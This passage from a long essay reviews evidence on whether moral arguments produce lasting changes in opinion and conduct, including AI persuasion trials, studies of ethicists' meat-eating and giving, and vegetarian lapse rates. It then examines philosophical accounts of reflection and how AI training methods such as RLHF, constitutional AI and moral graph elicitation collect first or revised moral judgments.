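| Hackenburg and colleagues, human persuaders | British policies | 5–10 months | 5% (not distinguishable from zero) |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, donations | Giving part of £1 | 4.5 months | None detected |

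The two AI trials on British politics suggest that persuasion fades quickly at first and then more slowly. The effect shrank by 60% in the first month, yet 14% of it remained after ten months. If it had kept shrinking by 60% a month, only about 0.01% would have remained. The trials used different AI models and different participants, so the exact curve is uncertain, but the early loss is clearly much faster than the later one.

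This makes the timing of the first measurement important. Hackenburg and colleagues took theirs as soon as the conversation ended, when the effect was at its peak. Broockman and Kalla took theirs three days later, so their "all" means all of the effect that remained by then and excludes any that had already faded. Costello and colleagues, however, measured belief immediately, so timing cannot explain why their effect lasted.

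Whether a change lasts may depend on the subject, though none of these trials tested this explanation. A person who believes the moon landings were faked usually has particular reasons, and if someone shows her that they are false, she has little to go back to. An opinion on housing policy depends on many considerations, and a persuader who stresses one side of them for 14 minutes changes only which ones are on the listener's mind, so the others come back within hours. Moral arguments could work in either way. A student who ate meat because she believed farm animals live well may not return to that belief after seeing evidence against it. A student who always knew about the suffering, but gave it more weight than usual for an hour, may soon weigh it as before.

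The 14-point difference in opinion among the Riverside students came from a questionnaire about a week after the class, so the fastest fading had probably already happened. If the difference then lasted as well as the change in Miami, it would still have been about 14 points the following spring. If it shrank by the same proportion as the effect in the British policy trial, it would have been about two points, but that is probably too low because the effect had already lasted a week.

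## Ethicists, ethics courses and lapsed vegetarians

Persuasion researchers have rarely followed anyone for much longer than a year. Ethicists, the philosophy professors who specialize in ethics, have been reading, teaching and debating moral arguments for decades. If arguments change conduct and the change lasts, ethicists should behave differently from their colleagues. But ethicists chose their field, so comparing them with other professors gives much weaker evidence than a randomized trial would.

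### What ethicists say and what they do

In *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors*, Schwitzgebel and Rust (2014) compared 198 ethicists with 208 other philosophers and 167 professors from other departments. They sent questionnaires to professors in five American states in early 2009, and 58% replied. Respondents rated actions on a nine-point scale from "very morally bad" to "very morally good," then answered questions about their own behavior.

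| | Ethicists | Other philosophers | Other professors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated regularly eating mammal meat as bad | 60% | 45% | 19% |
| Ate mammal meat at their last evening meal | 37% | 33% | 45% |
| Meals with mammal meat per week | 4.1 | 4.6 | 5.3 |
| Never ate mammal meat | 27% | 20% | 14% |
| Said a typical professor need not give to charity | 9% | 24% | 25% |
| Gave at least 3% of their income | 66% | 42% | 63% |

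Ethicists were three times as likely as professors outside philosophy to call eating meat bad, but the two groups differed much less in whether they had eaten it at their last dinner. The mismatch was even larger among young women in philosophy. *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (Schwitzgebel and Rust, 2011), a draft of the same paper, reports that 81% of women philosophers born in 1960 or later condemned eating meat, compared with 7% of men outside philosophy born before then. But 38% of these women had eaten meat at their last evening meal, compared with 37% of the other respondents. There were fewer than 30 of these women, so their true rate could be much lower or higher.

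The survey was too small to show whether ethicists ate less meat than professors outside philosophy. Among professors outside philosophy, 23% of those who condemned eating meat had eaten it the night before, compared with 51% of the rest, a gap of 28 points. Ethicists were 41 points more likely than these professors to condemn it. If opinion and diet were related in the same way among ethicists, they would have eaten meat less often by about 11 points (0.41 × 28). The actual difference was 8 points, with a 95% interval from 18.5 points less often to 2.2 points more often. That interval includes both the difference their opinions would predict and no difference.

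In one survey, ethicists did not eat less meat than other philosophers, although more of them condemned eating it. But the gap in opinion was only 15 percentage points, which would predict a difference in diet of at most four points, too small for the survey to detect.

Some respondents also seem to have made their behavior sound better than it was. Of those who said they ate mammal meat at one meal a week, 21% had eaten it the previous evening, though one meal a week implies at most one evening in seven, or 14%. Schwitzgebel and Rust had also sent many of the professors three emails that appeared to come from students. Of the 122 who received all three and said they answered every student email, only 31% had replied to all three. Some later explained that they had not counted emails from names they didn't recognize. Ethicists were no more or less likely than other philosophers to give answers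 that didn't match their behavior.

Ethicists had the most demanding views on charity but reported giving about as much as professors outside philosophy. To observe giving directly, Schwitzgebel and Rust promised half the professors that they would donate $10 to charity for a completed questionnaire. Ethicists replied at the same rate, 59%, with or without the offer. Among other philosophers, who reported giving the least, the offer raised the reply rate from 59% to 67%. The rise was barely statistically significant, but it is a reason not to rank the groups by their reported giving.

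In *The Behavior of Ethicists*, a summary of their research, Schwitzgebel and Rust (2014) combine 17 measures from several studies to count how often people did something arguably wrong, such as skipping elections, leaving cups behind at a conference or failing to return library books. Ethicists did so in 20.8% of observations and other philosophers in 21.1% (95% interval for the difference: −1.5 to +0.8 points). The interval is narrow because thousands of the observations concern emails and conference manners, but rules such as not slamming doors are not the kind of conclusion ethicists spend years arguing for. When every measure counts equally, the figures are 30.1% and 31.0%, still with no detectable difference.

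Some philosophers reply that morality can't be measured because it has no equivalent of blood pressure. *Why Aren't Ethicists More Ethical* (Blog of the APA, 2019) rejects this reply, though it calls phone calls to one's mother a measure that is "rough and suggestive at best." The measures here only need to show whether people act on particular opinions, not capture their whole character. Meat-eating and charitable giving are the most informative measures, because ethicists' opinions on them differ the most from other people's.

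### Where the German-language replication differed

All of this research came from one group until Schönegger and Wagner (2019), in *The moral behavior of ethics professors*, repeated the survey in a preregistered study of 417 professors in German-speaking countries. Ethicists again behaved no better than other academics on the great majority of issues. Their opinions were less consistently demanding than those of American ethicists, and on some issues more lenient than those of professors outside philosophy.

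Vegetarianism was the exception. German-speaking ethicists were more likely than the other groups to condemn eating meat, and they also reported eating less of it. According to Sneddon (2020), a response to the replication, 24% of the ethicists had eaten mammal meat at their last meal, compared with about 40% of each of the other groups.

The two surveys found similar shares of ethicists who ate no mammal meat, 30% in the German-language survey and 27% in the American one. They differ mainly in how ethicists compare with other philosophers. In America, ethicists were four percentage points more likely than other philosophers to have had meat for dinner, whereas in the German-speaking countries they were about 16 points less likely. If the German-language groups were of similar size, chance alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference. Attitudes to meat may have changed in the decade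 between the surveys, or American philosophers may differ from German-speaking ones.

In a later survey in mainland China, vegetarianism was again one of the few issues on which ethicists held stricter views, and their reported eating also matched those views. But only 368 of the 4,482 professors contacted replied, and those interested in ethics may have been the most likely to reply.

Sneddon asks why reflection might influence what ethicists eat but not their other behavior, and considers a dozen psychological explanations. He finds three plausible so far: people may already have feelings that support the conclusion, they may feel resistance to demands that seem burdensome, and they may sort themselves into social categories. For example, vegetarians are a familiar category with their own section on menus, but there is no everyday word for someone who gives away 6% of her salary. Schönegger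 and Wagner offer a simpler explanation, that giving up meat does a lot of good and is no longer very difficult.

These proposals are conjectures designed to fit one result, and nobody has tested them on ethicists. But if an argument does need help from feeling, cost or identity to change conduct, then finding no effect on emails or blood donation does not mean that arguments never have one.

### Why ethicists might not behave better

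Schwitzgebel favors the explanation that most people want to be about as good as the people around them. In *Aiming for Moral Mediocrity* (2018), he imagines an ethics professor, Max, who tells his class that eating meat is wrong, answers every objection, and then has a cheeseburger in the cafeteria. Max has sincerely changed his view, but his colleagues, friends and family still eat meat, so he merely concludes that everyone, including him, is behaving worse than he used to think.

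This fits the American survey fairly well, since ethicists stood out much more in their opinions than in what they ate for dinner. Schwitzgebel also cites a field experiment at Petrified Forest National Park in Arizona, where visitors were stealing the fossil wood. 1.7% of visitors took some when a sign asked them not to, compared with 8% when a sign said that many past visitors had. As he acknowledges, 92% still left the wood alone, so the experiment doesn't show that most people take their standards from others.

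The German-language ethicists who ate less meat than their colleagues are harder to explain in this way. They may compare themselves with other ethicists, many of whom are vegetarian. Schwitzgebel suggests another possibility, that someone who gives up meat may then feel entitled to ignore student emails or give less to charity. The evidence for such trade-offs, which psychologists call *moral licensing*, is shaky. In one careful attempt to repeat a well-known licensing experiment, the effect was 0.1 points on a seven-point scale. The idea also makes the theory hard to refute, because a critic can never measure every way a vegetarian might be behaving worse elsewhere.

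The professors may instead have changed as students and settled since. An ethicist who first read Singer at 20 might have cut back on meat then, and teaching the same essay at 50 would give her no new reason to change. This would reconcile the findings on professors with those on the Riverside students, who bought less meat after a single class. It would also make other philosophers a poor comparison group, because most of them studied some ethics too.

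If so, both groups of philosophers should eat less meat than other professors. In the American survey they did. When the published counts are combined, 35% of all philosophers had eaten mammal meat at their last evening meal, compared with 45% of other professors, a difference of 10 points with a margin of error of about nine. Nobody planned that comparison in advance, and other results do not fit the pattern. Philosophers outside ethics reported giving less to charity than professors in other departments, and in the German-language survey they ate about as much meat as those professors. People who become philosophers may also differ from other students before they study any philosophy. Only a study that followed philosophy students into their careers could show when, if ever, they changed.

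Ethicists might also use their skill at reasoning to excuse themselves. If they adjusted their principles to suit their habits, their opinions and conduct should match unusually well. Schwitzgebel and Rust found such a match for voting. The three groups voted equally often, about 1.1 times a year, but the correlation between thinking that voting is good and doing it was 0.36 for ethicists, 0.14 for other philosophers and 0.01 for other professors. Perhaps the ethicists who didn't vote had convinced themselves that people don't need to vote.

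The other results mostly count against this explanation. Across all the measures, opinion and conduct were about equally correlated in the three groups, at 0.20, 0.24 and 0.16. For charity, the correlation was weakest among ethicists, at 0.33 compared with 0.62 for professors outside philosophy. Ethicists also held stricter views than the other American professors on meat, charity and organ donation, whereas people looking for an excuse would hold more lenient ones.

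*The Calibration View of Moral Reflection* (2014), a post on Schwitzgebel's blog, describes a subtler excuse, in which a person admits that some act would be good but persuades herself that it isn't required of people like her. The survey would usually have missed this excuse because it mostly asked how good or bad actions were, not whether they were required. But it did ask how much a typical professor should give, and 91% of ethicists named a figure above zero.

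Schwitzgebel and Rust mention two more possibilities. Ethicists may think mainly about abstract questions that have little to do with everyday choices such as what to eat, although the survey found no significant difference in behavior between those who study practical issues and those who study the nature of morality. Alternatively, people who find it hard to behave well may be drawn to ethics, and studying it may improve their behavior to about average. A survey of established professors can't rule this out because it doesn't measure how they behaved before they studied ethics.

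### Ethics courses

Researchers can measure students before and after they study ethics, but few have looked at how the students behave. Schwitzgebel's 2013 review found only two studies of university ethics teaching that tried to measure behavior, both of business students who had a chance to cheat for money.

In one study, 230 students searched for words in puzzles, threw away their sheets and reported their scores, unaware that the researchers would retrieve the sheets from the trash. Sixteen percent claimed more words than they had circled, and students who had taken business ethics were no less likely to do so overall. Some of the apparent cheats may not have bothered to circle every word. In the other study, students reported their own scores on a trivia quiz. Students from a year group that had to take business ethics inflated their scores as much as an earlier group did when the reports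 were anonymous, but less when the reports were not anonymous. The course may have taught them what their professors expected without changing what they did in private.

Schwitzgebel also reanalyzed records from two universities that invited students to make small donations when they registered for classes. At the University of Zurich, 82% of philosophy students gave in their first semester, compared with 75% of other students. In the eighth semester, the figures were 83% and 73%. At the University of Washington, 38% of philosophy students gave in their first year and 31% in their last, compared with 21% and 19% of other students. Neither change among the philosophy students was distinguishable from chance.

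The philosophy students were more generous before their courses could have had much effect. This is *selection bias*, where a group differs because of who joins it rather than what happens to its members afterward. Most of the ten-point gap in generosity in Zurich's eighth-semester figures had been there at the start, but someone who saw only those figures might credit philosophy with all of it. However, the records are weak evidence that teaching has no effect. The Washington data are compatible with a fall of 17 points or a rise of three, and a student who took Singer seriously might have preferred a more effective charity to the ones on the form.

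There is far more research on what students say after ethics courses. Two meta-analyses from 2009 found average standardized effects of 0.28 for university students of business ethics and 0.42 for ethics teaching in the sciences. Watts and colleagues updated the science figures in 2017 with a review of 66 studies and concluded that such courses are generally effective. They pooled measures of reasoning, attitudes and knowledge, but a scientist can improve on all three and still manipulate her data.

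The underlying studies are often poor. In one that Schwitzgebel examined, 50 Finnish students took a 20-hour ethics course, and their average score on a test of moral sensitivity rose from 8.9 to 10.0 out of 34. The comparison group had six students, and their scores happened to fall, which helped turn a borderline improvement into a statistically significant difference. Researchers also tend to publish favorable results, and some courses teach what will be on the test. Schwitzgebel was most struck that the reported effects were not larger, given so many biases inflating them.

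### People who stop being vegetarian

Some people do change their diets for moral reasons, but vegetarian and vegan diets often don't last. Faunalytics, a research group that studies animal advocacy, surveyed more than 11,000 American adults in 2014. About 2% were vegetarian or vegan and another 10% had been in the past, so roughly five of every six people who had ever adopted such a diet had given it up. Of those who had stopped, about a third did so within three months and just over half within a year. The most common reasons were dissatisfaction with the food and worries about health.

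That is not quite the chance that a new vegetarian will lapse, because some current vegetarians will give up later and some former ones will start again. People may also have forgotten a brief attempt years ago, or may count a month of eating less meat as having been vegetarian.

People who give up meat for moral reasons seem more likely to stick with it. Health was the only reason for starting that most former vegetarians and vegans gave, whereas most current ones gave several, including concern for animals. Hodson and Earle (2018) analyzed answers from 1,313 current and former vegetarians and vegans in the same survey and found that political conservatives were more likely to have lapsed, partly because fewer of them had started out of concern for animals, the environment or the poor, and partly because they had felt less supported by other people.

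These findings come from comparing current vegetarians with people who had stopped, which can mislead in two ways. One is selection. Suppose 100 people become vegetarian every year, and 80 give up after six months while 20 continue for 20 years. At any time there will be about 40 short-term vegetarians and 400 long-term ones. More than nine in ten of the vegetarians a researcher meets will be long-term, although only two in ten of those who start last that long. Anything that distinguishes long-term vegetarians, such as having a vegetarian partner, will look typical of vegetarians in general.

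The other problem is *recall bias*, which occurs when people's memories of their past depend on what has happened to them since. Someone who gave up meat to lose weight may read about farms over the next ten years and come to remember animals as her reason for starting. Someone who has gone back to eating meat may prefer to remember trying a diet that didn't suit her rather than abandoning a principle. Moral motives would then seem to predict staying vegetarian even if they had made no difference. To avoid this, researchers would have to ask people their reasons when they start and then follow them, including the ones who give up.

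Lapsing is also weak evidence that a person's moral view has changed. More than a third of the former vegetarians and vegans in the Faunalytics survey said they were interested in trying the diet again. Some of them, like Max, may still have believed that eating meat is wrong.

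## Whether reflection gives a moral view more authority

Someone who reads Rachels, decides that eating meat is wrong and later changes her mind again has given at least two sincere answers to the same question. Measuring how often this happens does not settle which answer counts as her own view, or which is more likely to be correct. People who favor the answer she gave after thinking about it usually rely on an argument like this one:

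1. People revise their moral views in response to reasons.
2. Revised views last.
3. People act on their revised views.
4. A view that responds to reasons, lasts and guides conduct is a better sign than a first answer of what a person values, or of what is right.

If all of this is true, revised views deserve more weight than first answers.

Some changes of mind are plainly improvements. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, says that he would stop wanting a drink if he learned it was poison, and would stop wanting to see a man hanged if he learned the man was the defense attorney and not the accused. *Why We Need to Idealize Ethics* (2006), a blog post against a simple form of relativism, argues that if every attitude a person holds were automatically right for her, she could never make moral progress and would have no use for reflection. These are good reasons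 to think that a person's first answer can be mistaken, but her second answer can also contain a mistake that the first did not.

### What a person values and what is right

Someone who collects moral judgments, for example to train an AI system, may want to know what people value or what is right. Suppose keeping chickens in crowded sheds is wrong, but a student thinks about it for a year and concludes that chickens don't matter. An accurate record of her values has to include that conclusion, but someone looking for the right answer should reject it.

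Some philosophers think that something is valuable for a person because she would value it after an ideal process of reflection, so there is no further fact for her to get wrong. Carlsmith (2021) calls this view *idealizing subjectivism* in *On the limits of idealized values*. It had been roughly his own best guess, but in the essay he explains why he doubts that it can supply a single authoritative standard.

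### Whether people revise their views for reasons

The evidence that people respond to reasons when they change their moral views is mixed. If they do, a strong argument should move them more than a weak one, but it had little or no advantage with Herec's Czech students. Horne's participants, however, became less sure of a principle that conflicted with their judgment of a case, as a reasonable person might.

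People revise some moral views without having a reason to. They sometimes answer the same dilemma differently the second time, so the second answer is not always the more reasoned one.

First answers can also respond to reasons. Someone who sees a boy kicking a dog and immediately says that it is wrong has noticed the dog's pain, which is the relevant reason. *Reflective Equilibrium: Individual or Public?* argues that the public judges particular cases better than philosophers do in one respect, because the public's judgments are not tainted by prior commitments to principles. A philosopher who has defended a principle for 20 years has a motive to judge each new case in a way that fits it.

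### Reflective equilibrium

John Rawls gave the best-known account of careful moral reflection in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He started from *considered judgments*, those people make in conditions that suit moral thinking. He set aside judgments people make hesitantly, when upset or frightened, or when they stand to gain from the verdict.

This filter can exclude the revised view as well as the original one. A student who eats chicken every day stands to gain from concluding that eating chicken is fine, so her original view may not qualify. But if she has just watched footage from a factory farm, she may be too upset for her revised view to qualify either.

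The next step is to look for principles that fit and explain the considered judgments, and to adjust both until they agree. The standard version also requires examining rival principles "together with all relevant philosophical arguments for them" (Rawls, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*). Nobody could finish that task. A student who spends 50 minutes on one essay has barely begun it, and the Princeton students who spent a semester on arguments from both sides got further.

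Even someone who finished reflecting could be badly wrong. In *Is Reflective Equilibrium Enough?* (2010), Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath imagine a person who begins with the considered judgment that people are sometimes morally required to kill at random. He follows the method of reflective equilibrium perfectly and ends with a coherent set of beliefs that includes this judgment. The judgment would still be unreasonable. Defenders of the method can reply that he should have started from judgments he was justified in holding, but then much of the authority of his final view comes from those starting judgments and not from his reflection.

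Some defenders of the method accept a requirement of this kind. Baumberger and Brun hold that enough of a person's final commitments must be credible for some reason other than how well they fit together. Others argue against selecting the initial judgments in advance, as *Reflective equilibrium is enough* does. *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium* defends the method more generally, arguing that nobody can derive moral principles from morally neutral facts, so people have little choice but to appeal to human judgment somewhere.

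That defense gives people a reason to reflect, since they have no better method, but it does not guarantee they will reach the right answer. The method is better suited to finding out what someone values. The random killer's final beliefs are a very good guide to his values, however bad those values are. *The Methodological Irrelevance of Reflective Equilibrium* (2015) criticizes the method on this point, arguing that it is designed to describe our moral sensibilities and does not explain how moral knowledge is possible.

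### What a better-informed person would want

Other philosophers have proposed *full-information accounts* of a person's own good. They say that what is good for her is roughly what she would want for herself if she fully understood, in thought and imagination, her situation and the lives open to her. The same idea can also apply to her moral values.

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt called a desire rational if it would survive repeated and vivid exposure to the relevant facts, a process he named cognitive psychotherapy. He excluded changes caused by a speaker's prestige, evaluative language or rewards. Classes like those at Riverside would have trouble meeting these conditions, because the students read an essay that called a practice wrong, discussed it with someone who had a teacher's standing, and in some cases could sign a pledge in front of their classmates.

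Peter Railton's 1986 version concerns what the informed person would want her actual self to want. The two selves may have different needs. A student who knew everything about chicken sheds would learn nothing from a documentary about them, but she might still want her uninformed self to watch it.

Connie Rosati and David Sobel both doubted that this informed adviser has the authority these theories give her. *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (Rosati 1995) begins with choices such as the one between a religious and a secular life. Whichever life a person chooses, she will come to value some of what it offers, so each choice would change how she judges the alternatives. According to a review by Norlin (1995), Rosati also argued that a person's good must connect with what she cares about. An adviser who has learned everything may have changed so much that her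 wishes no longer matter to the person she advises.

Sobel objects that people value things partly because of what they don't know. Murphy (1999) quotes his claim that the limits these theories remove "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value." For example, a woman who has seen a slaughterhouse may no longer be able to enjoy her grandmother's roast pork as she did at ten. Although she now knows more about the pork, she may be worse at judging what the dinner was worth to her.

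Beaulieu (1997) replies to Rosati in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* by treating a person's ideals about what kind of person to be as part of her existing motives. An informed adviser would then start from those ideals and be less of a stranger to her. This reply helps more when her ideals are clear than when she is unsure whether she wants to become someone who cares about chickens.

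Enoch (2005), in *Why idealize?*, raised a different problem by comparing moral judgment to a watch. The time does not depend on what a watch shows, so a watch with a flat battery may show the wrong time, and people have a reason to charge it. If the watch's reading determined the time, it would always be correct and nobody would need to charge it. Reflection makes sense in the same way for someone who thinks there are moral facts to discover. But a philosopher who thinks a person's own attitudes determine what is valuable for her must find another reason to prefer the attitudes she would have after reflection.

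Sobel answered that there is such a reason. One version of it is that an uninformed desire may not be for what the person will actually get. A student who buys eggs because she imagines hens in a meadow doesn't show that she is content for hens to be caged. Enoch objected in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook* that such theories privilege some of our responses over others.

Sobel's answer works well for mistakes of fact. Carlsmith gives the example of a man who wants his puppy to be happy and doesn't know that it is an unfeeling robot. Correcting that mistake helps him get what he already wanted. Conflicts between values are harder. A student may care about animals, her grandmother's cooking and the price of lunch, and she could know everything about chicken sheds without knowing how much each of them should count.

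This suggests treating the two parts of an argument like Rachels's differently. If the essay corrects a student's false belief about how farm animals live, her revised view is probably better for both aims. But if it leads her to give suffering more weight, it remains an open question whether that new weight is really hers, or the right one.

### What lasting and acting add

The evidence that revised moral views last is thin, and the evidence that people act on them is only somewhat better. Even if the views did last and people did act on them, that would be little evidence that the views are right. Phillips (2020), reviewing McGrath's book *Moral Knowledge*, quotes her hypothesis that people can gain and lose moral knowledge in the same ways as ordinary empirical knowledge. If so, a student can forget why factory farming is wrong just as she can forget the proof of a theorem that is still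 true. What she eats is even weaker evidence, since buying bean burritos does not show that chickens matter morally. She might learn from it that going without chicken is easier than she expected, which could bear on how much morality can require of her.

Whether a view lasts and affects action matters more when the aim is to learn what someone values, because people usually expect a person's values to persist and to affect some of her choices. An opinion that disappears within hours is poor evidence of what she values, but a long-held opinion may only be a habit. Philosophers use "stable" in a different sense when they describe a view in reflective equilibrium. For Baumberger and Brun, such a view is stable when it balances the commitments a person started with against her aims in inquiry. A student might reach that balance one day and lose it the next when she hears a new argument. A person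 can also keep a prejudice all his life without examining it.

### Four students

Nora, Tom, Ines and Paul all read Rachels's essay in the same class. None of them objected to eating meat beforehand. The table shows what each thinks and does a year later.

| Student | Opinion of eating meat | Meat at lunch | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nora | Wrong | As often as before | She accepted the argument |
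| Tom | Fine | Less often | He rejected the argument, but ham now puts him off |
| Ines | Fine | As often as before | She accepted the argument, then forgot it |
| Paul | Fine | As often as before | He accepted the argument, then found a rebuttal |

A researcher with questionnaires and receipts sees only the two middle columns. If she trusts a revised view only when it lasts and the person acts on it, she will discount Nora's view, even though Nora still accepts the argument. Nora may not mean what she says. She may be *weak-willed*, meaning she acts against her own judgment of what she ought to do, like a smoker who sincerely wants to quit. Or she may be like Schwitzgebel's Max, believing that eating meat is wrong but content to behave about as well as her friends.

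The researcher could tell some of these explanations apart by changing how hard it is for Nora to eat a meatless lunch. If Nora chooses it when it is the default, or votes for an all-vegetarian canteen knowing she will have to eat there, she probably means what she says and has trouble acting on it by herself. If she does neither, she may give the animals very little weight against her own convenience. In that case her conduct reflects her values more accurately than her questionnaire answers do, but it still does not show that the argument she accepted is wrong.

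Tom's receipts suggest that he now thinks eating ham is wrong, but he denies it. A researcher who trusted his lunches over his stated opinion would be crediting him with a view he has considered and rejected. His disgust may still express a concern for pigs that he hasn't admitted to himself. The researcher could check by asking whether he would eat ham from a pig that had lived well. If that puts him off too, he is probably reacting to the ham itself and not to how the pig was treated.

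Ines and Paul have the same recorded opinions and purchases, so a rule based only on those can't tell them apart. Paul has decided that his lunch makes no difference to any animal, because the cafeteria orders the same number of chickens whatever he buys. Ines can't remember what the essay said. Only Paul's answer takes the essay's argument into account, so it is better evidence of what he thinks of the argument than Ines's answer is of what she thinks of it.

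A researcher can test this by showing Ines and Paul the essay again. If it persuades Ines a second time, she had forgotten the argument but was still ready to accept it. Paul should remain unpersuaded and be able to explain why. Haidt would suspect that Paul invented his rebuttal because he likes chicken. The researcher could check this by seeing whether Paul accepts the same reasoning when it is inconvenient. For example, if his rebuttal is that one person's choice never makes a difference, he should not mind when his neighbors don't vote.

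Paul has a reason for his view, but he may still be wrong. Cafeterias order in batches, and one extra lunch will occasionally trigger another order, so his average effect may not be zero. If he hears this reply, he may change his mind again, and it is unclear when he should stop reconsidering. Carlsmith finds the same difficulty with ideal reflection. If someone proposes to settle a person's values by having ten copies of that person think for a thousand years, Carlsmith sees no reason not to ask for a hundred copies.

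### Indoctrination, one-sided arguments and order

A man whose parents taught him that some families are impure may believe it all his life and refuse to eat with them. His view lasts and guides his conduct, so an argument that based a view's authority on these two features alone would favor indoctrination. Defenders of the argument can reply that it also requires the view to respond to reasons, and that the man would probably have believed the opposite if his parents had taught him that.

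Carlsmith considers testing a method of persuasion by asking whether it would have worked whatever its content. If so, that counts against it. But he points out that people also come to love whichever town they grow up in, and few would call that brainwashing. The test can also miss dangerous cases. He imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods and regularly turns its readers into egoists. It works because of its content, yet an altruist who learns about it may reasonably refuse to read it.

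Readers whom the novel had turned into egoists would say that it had improved them, so asking them afterward would not help. Asking them beforehand which methods of thinking they trust is better, but it treats their current opinion of those methods as beyond criticism. Asking both before and after is a stricter test. If a person approves of a way of thinking before she tries it and still approves after seeing where it leads, this at least rules out the possibility that only her converted self approves.

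One-sided exposure is a more ordinary problem. Suppose that 30 of 100 students condemn eating meat at first. After an essay against meat, 45 would condemn it, and after an equally good essay in its defense, only 20 would. If neither essay pushes anyone away from the view it defends, 20 students condemn eating meat and 55 accept it regardless of which essay they read. The other 25 agree with whichever essay they read. Someone who used only Rachels's essay would count those 25 as opponents of eating meat, although they would have accepted it after reading the other essay.

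Giving everyone both sides makes the revised view more trustworthy, though someone still has to decide which arguments to include and how well to present each. First answers have the same problem, since most of the students had seen a lot of restaurant advertising for chicken before they encountered Rachels's argument.

The order in which people hear arguments may affect their conclusions, even when the arguments are balanced. Experiments suggest that order affects how philosophers and other people judge pairs of cases. Carlsmith worries that this could persist under ideal conditions, so that two versions of a person who read all the same books in different orders would end up with different values. Researchers can reduce the problem by varying the order between groups and trusting the conclusions that stay the same. Some probably would, such as the rejection of a life devoted to eating bricks,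 which Carlsmith doubts many plausible versions of himself would choose.

When the order in which a student reads two essays changes her verdict, the response depends on the aim. A researcher who wants to represent her values can record that she is torn, which may be true. If the aim is to find out whether she may eat the chicken, she will need a better argument than either essay, because the order in which she read them has no bearing on the right answer, if there is one.

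## Training AI on first answers or on revised ones

A student can stay torn about eating chicken indefinitely, but a developer who trains an AI system on her judgment usually has to record it as a label, such as which of two replies is better. That label may depend on when the developer asks her and what she has read by then.

### What training methods record

The most popular method in 2024 was *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024, *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*). Paid raters compare possible replies. Developers use the comparisons to train a *reward model*, which gives each reply a score, and then adjust the main system until its replies score well. In a common version, the chance that a rater prefers reply A to reply B is 1/(1 + e^−(*a* − *b*)), where *a* and *b* are their scores. The scores are equal if raters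 are evenly split, and A's score is about 1 higher if 73% prefer A.

Raters can make these comparisons without hearing an argument or discussing anything, so on moral questions they mostly give first answers, unless a developer's instructions settle the question. A rater told to mark down any reply that condemns a user's diet is applying someone else's view, which may be a revised one.

In another method, *constitutional AI*, developers write a short list of principles, called a constitution, and a language model uses it to judge which replies are better. Anthropic has used one for its Claude models. The drafters have presumably argued about the principles, so the list records their revised views. But no person judges the individual cases, and the drafters might reject some of the verdicts the model reaches using their principles.

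In 2023, Anthropic researchers and others asked the public for principles. Participants submitted statements online and voted on one another's, and the statements with the broadest support went into the constitution. Participants saw one another's statements but no developed arguments for or against them, so their votes were closer to first answers. Some of the results were too vague to need much reflection, such as "The AI should always do the right thing," which Klingefjord and colleagues quote.

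Developers have kept changing these methods since 2024, but anyone who uses human moral judgments still has to collect them either before or after people have thought about the question. A few research groups have deliberately collected them afterward.

### Interviews that lead to a revised view

Klingefjord and colleagues argue against averaging people's values, because people learn. A new parent may realize that her old ideas about discipline missed something, and an average would give her old ideas and her new ones the same weight. The researchers instead propose *moral graph elicitation*, a method for finding out which values people consider wiser than others.

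They tested it on 500 Americans who matched the population in age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant picked one of three questions a user might ask a chatbot, including one from a Christian girl considering an abortion. GPT-4 then interviewed the participant about what the chatbot should consider in its answer. If the participant gave a slogan such as "abortion is murder," GPT-4 could ask what good the slogan was meant to protect, or ask about a choice from the participant's own life. GPT-4 then wrote a card listing what the participant would pay attention to, such as whether the girl knew someone with more life experience who could help her. Participants could edit the card until it seemed right.

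GPT-4 also wrote stories in which a fictional person moves from one participant's value to another's. Participants read three of these and said whether the person had become wiser. When most of them said yes, the researchers drew an arrow from the old value to the new one. This produced a graph of 85 values and 100 arrows. The researchers used PageRank, a method designed for ranking web pages, to find the wisest values for each kind of situation. PageRank gives an arrow more weight when it comes from a value that ranks highly.

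Participants liked the process, which took about 15 minutes. Some 89% thought their own value had ended up in a fair place on the graph, and 70% said they had learned something about other people's values. The value most common among women who had considered an abortion rose to the top of the PageRank results as the researchers added more participants' votes, but it slipped slightly in a simple vote count. This is only one example, but it suggests that the method can pick out people with relevant experience without anyone naming them as experts.

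None of this shows that participants revised a view and kept it. The researchers define one value as wiser than another if a person who learns to choose by it no longer needs the old one. That describes a lasting change in how someone makes choices, but participants gave a quick verdict on a fictional character, and the paper reports no follow-up. The researchers also designed the stories to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom, and they acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people. Giving some participants a story about the opposite change would help show how much the stories influenced their answers.

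Klingefjord and colleagues had not yet trained a model on the graph. They suggested that raters or a language model could score each reply by how well it follows the highest-ranked value for the situation.

An interview can also help someone find better words for what she already thought, without changing her mind. In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2025) tested a dialogue that could change people's views or just help them express those views. In the larger of their two studies, 21 people watched a simulated character gather apples on a grid where it and three others each owned an orchard. Participants judged whether the character was behaving respectfully in a few examples and explained why. GPT-3.5 generated guesses about which features they were relying on and suggested others. Participants responded to these suggestions and could revise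 their judgments, and a third of them did. They then judged the example for which the system's prediction was least certain.

A language model read each participant's conversation and predicted that person's verdicts on new examples. Its accuracy, with respectful and disrespectful cases weighted equally, was 68% with the reflective dialogue and 59% without it. In the other study, where nine people decided whom a self-driving car should spare, the figures were 65% and 53%.

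These results do not show that revised views are better to train on. Participants gave the test verdicts right after the dialogue, so the researchers measured how well the model predicted revised views. If GPT-3.5 gave someone an idea, the model also read that idea in the conversation, which made the person's later verdicts easier to predict. Several participants did change their definition of respect after reading GPT-3.5's suggestions. But Blair and colleagues say the dialogue also helped when people's opinions were fixed, so some of the improvement probably came from clearer explanations.

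Collecting more labels was sometimes a better use of participants' time than dialogue. In the self-driving study, a simple neural network trained on 30 verdicts from one person predicted that person's other verdicts with 79% accuracy, compared with 65% for the dialogue, which used six examples. In the orchard study, where people meant very different things by "respectful," a similar network was only 59% accurate.

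### Reflection in groups

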